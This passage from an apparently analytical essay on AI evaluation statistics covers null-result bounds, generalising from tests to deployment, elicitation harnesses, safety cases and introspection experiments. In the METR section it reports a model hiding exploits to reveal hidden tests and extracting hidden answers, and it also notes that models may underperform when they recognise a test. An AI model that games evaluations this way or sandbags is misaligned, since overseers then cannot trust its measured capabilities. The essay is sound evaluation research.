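Ferrara excluded Qwen3-14B because its answers were unreadable. The model reasons at length before answering, and the 128-token limit cut off nearly all of its answers. Ferrara reports no rerun with a higher limit. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which also reasons first, stayed in the study, but the limit cut off most of its answers too. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about models that reason before they answer.

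#### Unreadable answers

The bound covers only sampling error, but the result depends much more on how the analyst treats unreadable answers. Ferrara's main analysis drops every pair that contains one. Counting unreadable answers as no detection instead moves the pooled d′ in the dose trials from 0.0039 to −0.122. On the AUROC scale, the new value is roughly two percentage points below 0.5, which is more than ten times the quoted margin.

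The shift occurs because altered runs produce unreadable answers more often than shams do (14.4% against 11.1% in the breadth trials). So the alteration does affect the models' behaviour, but an unreadable answer is not a report of the alteration. The claim that the models detect alterations no better than chance holds under both scoring methods, since the second moves the estimate further from detection. The claim that altered runs and shams are equivalent within 0.15 points in both directions holds only under the first method.

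#### An answer that never varies

In the eight-model trials, all 190 of Qwen2.5-7B's readable answers were that nothing had changed. A constant answer makes *H* and *F* equal, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A model that detects nothing would get this score, but so would one that detects alterations and has a strong bias toward answering "no".

Ferrara also asked the models how confident they were. Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence in its "no" was 0.86 in shams and 0.62 in altered runs, and its confidence separates the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). The paper's AUROC formula accepts either a yes-or-no answer or a stated probability as the detection score. Ferrara defines reportability as the degree to which a model's output carries information about a change to its computation, and stated confidence is part of the output. By that definition, one of the eight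 models shows a positive result, and the null holds only for the yes-or-no answer. Ferrara reports this exception in the abstract.

The positive result also needs caution. Ferrara selected it as the largest of eight estimates without correcting for that selection. It would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction if the 190 answers were independent, but they come from only 24 benchmark items. In the worst case, where repeated runs of an item always agree, the standard error would double and the interval would reach 0.5. Ferrara also compared it only with shams, so the drop in confidence could be a reaction to any disturbance. On the scale used here, the result is at most a detected effect and not yet a specific one.

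#### The sentence the data support

The results from the two models behind the bound support a narrow but strong claim: "When asked immediately after an alteration at layer 16 whether anything had changed, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B gave readable yes-or-no answers that beat chance by at most 0.11 percentage points of AUROC (95% confidence)." A report should add that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence did differ between altered runs and sham runs. For the other six models, it can state only that their answers showed no detection in a test that nobody had validated on those models.

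## How far a result reaches beyond the conditions tested

Regulators and customers seldom care what a model did in one laboratory's test. They want to know what it can do, or what it will do once people are using it. Take the model that failed all 50 attempts to break into the practice server, which put its success rate there below 5.8%. To get from "did not, under these conditions" to "cannot", the laboratory has to believe five further things:

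1. Real users will get no more out of the model than the testers did.
2. The test inputs represent those the model will meet in use.
3. The practice server is no harder to break into than a real one.
4. The released model is the one that the laboratory tested.
5. Nobody will later build tools that make it better at this.

These are linking assumptions. Each needs separate support because the 50 attempts provide no evidence for any of them, and 5,000 attempts wouldn't either.

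### Test inputs that represent use

Kaur shows that, without such an assumption, a test that finds no harmful answers puts no limit on the harm rate under other conditions. Let *Q* be the distribution of test inputs and *P* the distribution of inputs in use. If a run of prompts from *Q* produces no harmful answers, that limits the harm rate under *Q*. But the harmful answers may all come from a region of inputs that is very rare in *Q* and very common in *P*, and then the rate under *P* can be close to 100%.

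Suppose a model answers every English request safely and every Welsh request harmfully. If one in 10,000 of the prompts in the testers' pool is in Welsh, a random sample of 520 will produce no harmful answers 95% of the time. The resulting limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers is correct for that pool, but a service whose users write in Welsh would get a harmful answer to every request.

With even a rough assumption about how *P* relates to *Q*, an evaluator can again put a limit on the harm rate in use. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so the limit is 5.7%. If instead the test represents 95% of real traffic and the evaluator knows nothing about the rest, the limit is about 5.5%, because every request in the other 5% might draw a harmful answer. Testing more prompts of the same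 type would barely lower this second limit.

To support the assumption, an evaluator needs a sample of real inputs. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. Similarity was measured first by shared words and then by a neural network's representation of each sentence. By shared words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. By sentence representation, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. On other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a laboratory that runs both still doesn't cover the range of real use.

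The comparison leaves out real attacks, the traffic that matters most for severe harms. LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, and designers of adversarial benchmarks want their prompts to differ from that. AdvBench could therefore be far from ordinary queries and still close to real attacks. Kaur makes no claim about whether AdvBench resembles real attacks, because no large public collection of them seems to exist. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

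Similar wording also does not reliably predict similar behaviour. Two requests with no words in common may both be refused, while putting a refused request into the past tense can get an answer. Evaluators can test whether a result holds across such changes by rewording the benchmark's requests, translating or encoding them, or wrapping them in role-play. They can also hold back whole families of attacks and compare the success rates of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Kaur calls this property structural generalisation and requires it, along with enough trials and representative inputs, for any inference from a test to deployment. In Kaur's assessment, the main evaluation programmes, including those of METR and the UK AI Security Institute, do more about structural generalisation than about the other two conditions.

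### Elicitation as strong as a real user's

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual ways to improve a trained model's performance. Testers can write prompts that encourage planning, provide tools such as a command line, pick the best of several answers, build a scaffold, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

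ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for example, gives two sets of scores for the same model, both released on the same day in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The two sets differ in the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). Scores depend on how few actions the model needs compared with people, so they are not simply the share of games it finishes.

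| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. A tester who had only the Standard harness could have raised the effort from medium to maximum, seen the gains shrink from 16 points to 3, and concluded that the model was close to its limit. Diminishing returns on one setting are therefore poor evidence that elicitation is complete.

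Both scores are valid, but they support different claims. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model does with the features its developer designed for it. A claim that Astra cannot do something has to hold with the Provider Adapter, since customers can use those features. Comparing one model's score from the Standard harness with another's from the Provider Adapter is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%.

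OpenAI had already found a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra suggest a similar effect.

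Older cases follow the same pattern. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, produced the rise mentioned at the start, from 5% to 100% on one set of Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests. The team was exploring whether language models could reproduce the systematic approach of a human security researcher (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). SC Media's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research* reports that no model had come close to passing in Meta's own experiments. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, adds that Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities was true, but that its tests had given it no good reason to believe so.

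Stein-Perlman also compares two evaluators' scores on the same part of RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic measured 0.21 for the model often called Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the evaluators is ten times the gap between the models. Anthropic cautions that its scores are not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman only assumes that weaker elicitation explains Anthropic's lower score. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.21 could not tell from it that another team had measured more than twice that score for the same model.

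The number of attempts is also part of elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, a user who makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer has a 65% chance of getting one. A test that allows a single attempt measures how well the model does for a user who tries once.

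#### Whose elicitation the test has to match

A claim about misuse by people depends on the assumption that the testers do at least as well as the attackers it covers. The AI Security Institute distinguishes attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving testers an advantage over attackers by letting them fine-tune a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If the model still fails at the harmful task, the assumption is reasonable for an ordinary criminal. It is much weaker for a state that can train the model on a private database of software flaws, and it is false for anyone who can download the weights and has more skill than the testers.

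*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes a thorough effort, in which testers revise prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning on a separate set of tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. They then submit their records and transcripts for independent review. The results from ARC-AGI-3 are a reason to add a second team with different methods. If that team quickly beats the first team's score, the first score was limited by the testers rather than by the model.

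When the concern is harm by an AI system acting alone, no human attacker sets the standard for testing, so testers have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart consider it unclear how anyone could justify claiming to have done this. A model may also underperform when it recognises a test, so its score can be too low no matter how skilled the testers are.

### Proxy tasks no harder than the real one

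Evaluators test dangerous capabilities with proxy tasks rather than real attacks on targets such as a working power station. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. Barnett and Thiergart state that failure at a proxy supports a claim of inability only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a second route exists, a model can fail the proxy and still do the harm. A model that cannot exploit a memory error, for instance, might get into a company's network by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

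Goemans and colleagues ask only that performance on the proxy correlate with or strongly predict performance on the real task. Correlation is enough for ranking models, but it can hide the models that matter here, those that fail the proxy but can do the real task.

To test the assumption that anyone who can do the real task can also pass the proxy, an evaluator can give the proxy to people who have done the real task and count how many fail. If 20 experienced intruders all pass, then at most 14% of people like them would fail, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation that bounds a model's success rate. This supports the assumption for people but less well for models, because a model's strengths can be distributed very differently from a person's, and a model may not need a skill that every human intruder has.

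The pass mark also requires evidence. The template by Goemans and colleagues requires the developer to know how a technically skilled person with no hacking experience scores using only an internet search, and how a cybersecurity apprentice scores. Without these baselines, nobody can say which score would amount to real help. The baselines are approximate, because volunteers in a study may not try as hard as someone who wants to break in. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators may prefer tasks on which the model does badly, and recommend that outsiders check the selection.

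### The same model, now and later

Developers often test a model before they finish training it. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a forum post about the launch, notes that the bioweapons evaluations used different checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from the released model. Early testing can reveal a danger while there is time to respond, but the results apply to the released model only if later training did not change the ability in question.

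To support the assumption that a released model behaves like the checkpoint tested, a developer can list what changed between them and rerun part of the test on the released model. A small rerun can detect a large change but can't rule out a modest one. If the checkpoint had no successes in 299 attempts and the released model has none in 50, the released model's own data limit its success rate only to 5.8%. Applying the checkpoint's 1% limit to the released model still depends on the assumption that the two are alike.

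A claim of inability can also become false without any change to the model. Two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, so a developer who had called a model safe because it scored half the danger threshold could have lost that margin to a better harness. Goemans and colleagues offer three safeguards against this:

- thresholds low enough to leave room for improvement
- regular checks of leaderboards and developer forums for new techniques
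- written procedures for revising the argument and, if necessary, taking the model offline

People who find a better technique may keep it to themselves, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Nobody can withdraw weights that others have already downloaded, so a claim about an open-weight model has to hold for as long as copies exist. The AI Security Institute suggests that today's most intensive elicitation might help forecast what models will do later, which would help developers choose a safety margin, but it describes this only as promising.

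Developers sometimes need a result to apply to a model that does not exist yet. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this plan. Two are that the precursors appear first and that enough training separates them from the dangerous abilities to allow a test in between. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can rigorously justify either assumption at present.

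### How a safety case states an inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for AI, the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt them formally, in 1965. Goemans and colleagues apply the method to hacking in a template for an inability argument, which is an argument that the system could not do the harm even with no safeguards. A safety case can instead argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the system would behave well even though it could do harm.

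The template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. One example is the risk that the model could help a technically skilled person without hacking experience find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice would.

| Step | What the developer claims | Main support | Weak point named in the template |
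|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | The list includes the easiest ways to cause harm | Threat analysis by outside experts and government | Some methods of attack are secret |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the hacking challenges is no real help to this attacker | Expert judgement, and the scores of people at each skill level | Evaluators may choose tasks the model does badly on |
| Elicitation | The testers got as much from the model as the risk requires | Records, fine-tuning and independent review | Attackers may have better techniques or data |
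| New kinds of attack | The developer will notice them and respond | Monitoring and emergency procedures | Harm may come faster than the response |

The test score and any statistical limit on it are evidence for one claim near the bottom of this structure. The other claims need different evidence, and the template is useful because it shows where there is none. Goemans and colleagues leave three premises as "an assumption unsupported by evidence". The first, that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. The second, that a proxy's quality depends only on the choice of tasks and the pass mark, could be false. So could the third, that they have identified every important reason why testers might elicit less than a model can do.

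I would add the first step in the table to the weak points.

Testing only the easiest attacks is enough if models gain abilities in order of difficulty, but a model could be useless to a novice and still save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they call for research on how AI might increase the scale and frequency of attacks as well as attackers' skill.

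The template also treats each claim as simply true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. If each of the five linking assumptions has a 90% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 59%. If they are not independent, it could be as low as 50%. A developer who is fairly confident in each assumption may therefore have little reason to be confident in the conclusion that the model "cannot" do something.

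Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers relied largely on them. Stein-Perlman reports that by 2025 Anthropic said its Opus 4 model might have dangerous biological capabilities, while the weaker Sonnet 4 remained below the company's thresholds. Once a developer says a model might have dangerous capabilities, its case for releasing that model has to rest on safeguards.

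### The call to declare assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If an assumption lacks support, they argue, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests. On the scale used here, the claim then remains a bound.

They also propose that regulation could halt development if the justifications are inadequate, which is much more contentious than disclosure. They argue that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for AI systems that act autonomously, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would stop work on any system where autonomous action is a serious risk. Someone who rejects that consequence can still support publishing the list, which takes little effort and shows readers where to disagree.

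Work on safety cases has developed the idea, though mostly in non-binding proposals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument built on "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and states that such a sketch might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* draws on older safety-critical industries, where engineers assess their confidence in an argument and maintain the safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. That practice suits claims of inability, because a new version or a better tool can overturn them. Kaur's reporting template replaces some of the assumptions with measurements, such as the distance between the test prompts and each kind of deployment traffic.

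### Academic papers that generalise from older models

Academic papers often generalize in the same way, from one model in one configuration to "AI", without stating any assumption. *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised September 2026) measures how far the tested models were behind the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a bibliographic database and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. They used a language model to extract the details, mostly from titles and abstracts. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest model available at the time of the evaluation, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

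The median gap is 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grows by about 4 points a year. Its size depends heavily on a guess about dates, because only 18.4% of the full texts give an evaluation date. For the other papers, the audit assumes that the evaluation took place 180 days before publication. Assuming 365 days reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, it is 3.52 points. The typical delay may therefore be longer than 180 days, although researchers who state their dates may also choose newer models. The audit treats 12 points as one model generation, so the typical paper is between about a third of a generation and nearly a whole generation behind.

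Readers can rarely tell how well the researchers drew out the model's abilities. An audit found that among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclose whether it was on. Only 1.2% of the full texts that the audit could assess report every applicable setting. The odds that an abstract draws a conclusion about AI in general rise by about 23% a year.

The audit also counts papers that combine three problems: a model at least a generation behind, weak or undisclosed elicitation, and a general conclusion with no human comparison. In fields where readers would expect such a comparison, 8.9% of papers have all three. If either a general conclusion or a missing comparison counts as the third problem, the share is 36.8%.

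Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The data did not support this, with an estimated difference of −0.29 points (95% interval −0.79 to 0.20). The null is informative because the interval extends only 0.2 points in the expected direction, which is far less than the overall gap to the frontier. However, errors in labelling the conclusions could have hidden a somewhat larger effect.

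None of this shows that any particular paper is wrong, because the audit reran no evaluations and a finding about an old model may still hold for a new one. Gringras and Salahshoor give the invented example of a clinical study in which researchers tested only GPT-4o mini, without reasoning, tools or web search, and concluded that language models fail at diagnosis. A newer model might fail too, but someone would have to test it.

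## What a positive result in a behavioural test supports

People overstate positive results too. If a model breaks into a practice server once, the laboratory could write that the model broke into the server, that it can break into this server fairly often, or that it is a capable hacker. One success supports only the first of these sentences. Before writing the last one, the laboratory has to:

1. confirm that the success happened, and see whether the same set-up produces it again
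2. rule out a false positive, such as a grading error or a cheat
3. estimate how often the model succeeds
4. show that it also succeeds at tasks outside the test

### Confirming the success

The easiest way to confirm a positive result is to replay what the model produced. If the model wrote code that broke into a server, someone can run that code against a fresh copy of the server without involving the model. If the code works again, the break-in was real, even if the model writes such code only once in a hundred attempts.

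Rerunning the model tests whether it will succeed again, but a few failed reruns are weak evidence against the original success. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will fail ten reruns in a row about 35% of the time.

The original success should not count towards the rate, because it is the reason the laboratory took an interest. If testers stop at the first success and divide one by the number of attempts, their estimate for a model with a true rate of 10% will be 26% on average. Running a new batch of attempts, with its size fixed beforehand, avoids this bias.

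### Graders and cheating

A grader that occasionally accepts a wrong answer barely changes an average score, but it can record a success when every attempt failed. If it wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, a model that never succeeds has a 64% chance of at least one recorded success in 50 attempts. This is another reason to read the transcripts when there are few recorded successes. Evaluators can also plant plausible failures among the outputs and count how many the grader passes.

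Cheating is harder to deal with, because the model did get a passing score and evaluators have to decide what that score means. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, ran into this problem when trying to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts, not how long the agent can keep running.

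METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and Sol's estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how the cheating attempts are scored.

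| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

All three ways of scoring runs in which the model cheated have a flaw. Counting these runs as failures treats the model as unable to solve the tasks honestly, though it may never have tried. Discarding them can skew the result unless the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, and it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can get a passing score by any means, which is a different ability from software engineering.

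METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Even 11.3 hours could be too high, since any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success. The evaluators would have to close the loopholes and test again, because more runs of the same tasks would not help much. METR believes that the prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats.

METR concluded that Sol's software and research abilities are not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can examine those. The transcripts leave little doubt that Sol sometimes cheats in tests like these, but they are weak evidence of how long a task it can complete honestly.

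### Three successes in ten

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

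Those three successful runs establish that Mythos Preview can complete this attack under AISI's conditions. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed, because the exact 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts is about 7% to 65%. Even the lower end is high enough to matter for some purposes, since ten independent attempts at that rate would give an attacker about an even chance of getting in.

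The interval also describes one simulated network, so the sample size for company networks in general is one. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit, so a higher limit would probably raise the rate.

AISI concludes that the model is at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has given it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. I think the wording of AISI's conclusion is close to right. The plural "systems" goes a little beyond one simulated network, but the conditions are in the same sentence as the claim, where readers will see them.

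A month later, a newer checkpoint of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at the same attack, according to AISI results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The success rate doubled, but the interval for 6 of 10 runs from 26% to 88% and overlaps most of the earlier one. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

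Other evidence points towards an improvement. The earlier checkpoint had failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network surrounding that equipment. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reports that no other model had done so. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the two comparisons together would give a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but short of the usual standard.

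Measuring partial progress can provide more information than counting completed attacks. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Failed runs also count toward these averages, so they can distinguish two models with fewer attempts, although ten runs of 32 steps are still only ten trials.

### When the tasks are too easy

A model can also do so well that the test no longer measures how good it is. In May 2026, METR gave the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time each task takes a skilled person, then finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. If the model still completes most of the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% only when extended beyond the data, and the crossing point depends on the curve's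 assumed shape.

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so a result of "at least 16 hours" reflects the limit of the tasks more than the model's ability. Models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours could both be reported this way, so the figure cannot be used to rank two models that have both reached the ceiling, or to tell whether progress has slowed. Sol's interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, which shows how little the tasks constrain an estimate in this range.

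### Success beyond the test items

A program that only looks up stored answers to a test's questions would get a perfect score on that test and fail any other question. A perfect score is therefore compatible with having no ability outside the test, and asking the same questions again cannot distinguish such a program from one with broader ability.

No language model is a lookup table of stored answers, but a general claim about one still needs a premise in addition to the score. The premise might be that the model could not have stored the answers, because nobody had written the questions when its training ended. In practice, this premise fails through contamination, in which test items or their answers get into the training data. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions that were online before its training ended, and 50% of equally hard questions written afterwards. The 50% is the better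 estimate of how well it answers new questions.

If a model solves all 20 new items drawn at random from some source, the zero-event calculation gives a 95% confidence lower bound of 86% on its success rate for items from that source. A claim about other kinds of item requires tests with new wordings, settings or types of task.

The format of the task also affects how plausible it is that the model memorised the answer. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by recalling one letter. In a 32-step attack on a live network, a memorised answer would have to fit whatever the servers returned at each step, so pure memorisation is a less plausible explanation, although a published walkthrough of the same network could still help the model a great deal.

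For some risks, one real success is enough to require a response, even if it doesn't show that the model has a general ability. If a model gives a stranger working instructions for a nerve agent, the instructions can do the same harm whether the model reasoned them out or copied them from a web page. Barnett and Thiergart argue that security measures must guard against every capability a model has demonstrated, and must go beyond that.

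This reply works when a model succeeds at the harm itself or at something directly usable for it, but not when it succeeds at a proxy task. Memorising the solution to a practice challenge doesn't enable a model to attack any other server, so the laboratory has to rule out memorisation before treating success on the challenge as a warning about real attacks.

### Can models notice a concept injected into their activations?

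Replication does not settle every positive result. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first released October 2025), a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models can notice a change to their own activations. Other groups have repeated the experiment and still interpret it in different ways.

To make a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, noticed the injection before it mentioned the word, and gave a coherent answer.

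Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one, which puts the false-alarm rate below 3% at 95% confidence. If about 10 of 50 injected trials succeeded, a difference this large would arise by chance roughly once in 100,000 times. The 20% figure is somewhat optimistic because Lindsey chose the layer and strength that gave the best result, but that choice cannot explain the whole effect. In a second run with a slightly different prompt, 18% of 50 trials succeeded.

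So the injection did something that the model's answers reflect. The dispute is over what the model detects.

#### A shift towards "yes"

Adding a pattern to a model's activations might simply make it more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This control doesn't fully rule out a general push towards "yes", because the push changes an answer only if it outweighs the model's preference for "no". If the model is less sure of its "no" when asked about injected thoughts, the same push could change that answer without changing the others.

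In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) looked for such a push towards "yes" in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They measured logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word, instead of counting answers. With the strongest injection at the earliest layer, the score of "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and were almost identical in size. By the experiment's scoring rule, the model "detected" up to 97% of injections, but all of these apparent detections came from a general push towards "yes".

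In Llama 3.1 8B, the yes-or-no test therefore supports only a detected effect. But Hahami and colleagues also ran tests in which a general push towards "yes" would not help. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they asked which of two sentences had the stronger injection, it was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These are the best results from many settings, and performance fell to chance when they injected the concept in later layers. Still, picking the best of many settings could not raise accuracy from 10% to 88% by luck, so some information about the location of the change does reach the model's answer.

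*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares the detection question with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" in the same model and also finds a correlation of 0.999, but draws a different conclusion. It presents the correlation as confirmation that the "yes" answers reflect real sensitivity to the injection. This is hard to accept, because a correlation shows that two shifts rise and fall together, and if they are also equal in size, the detection question adds no information beyond the arithmetic question.

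Results from larger models are more favourable. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. In these models, injection mostly lowered the odds of "yes" on unrelated factual questions. On the question about injected thoughts, it raised the odds of "yes" in the middle layers, even when the model went on to answer "no". A uniform shift toward "yes" on all questions cannot explain that difference.

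They also found a narrower bias, towards agreeing with strange claims in prompts that resemble the original. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore discount those layers and rely on the ones where the model reports its own injections more often than it agrees with any of these other claims. They had once taken that difference as evidence of direct access to internal states, but lost confidence after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself also made it disappear.

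*Latent Introspection* (2026), a separate study with similar findings, reports almost no shift on questions the model answers reliably, but a shift of up to 26 percentage points on questions it often gets wrong. The largest shift on questions about injections was 39 points, though in several conditions the shift was larger on the questions the model often gets wrong.

The nearest thing to a reply from Lindsey is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which he co-wrote. If detection came from a single direction in the activations that promotes "yes", pushing the activations one way along any line would produce "yes" and pushing them the opposite way would not. The experimenters took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B usually detects and pushed the activations from one concept towards the other, then the reverse. Both pushes triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. A single direction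 explains a substantial part of the variation between concepts, but it cannot be the whole mechanism. For larger models, then, the evidence still supports the claim that some injections, at certain layers and with certain prompts, make them report an injected thought more often than a simple bias towards "yes" would.

#### Internal changes and odd inputs

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has changed my activations" and "something is unusual here" are true in exactly the same trials, so the success rate cannot show which of them the model detects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates the two by adding trials with no injection but an odd prompt, which tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

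Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced the original pattern, with a fair number of detections and few false alarms in ordinary control trials. When they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they also labelled many of the odd prompts as injections. This alone proves little, because neither answer lets a model correctly report that it detected something strange. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, a manipulated prompt. Llama then performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the two-way result and failed the three-way test.

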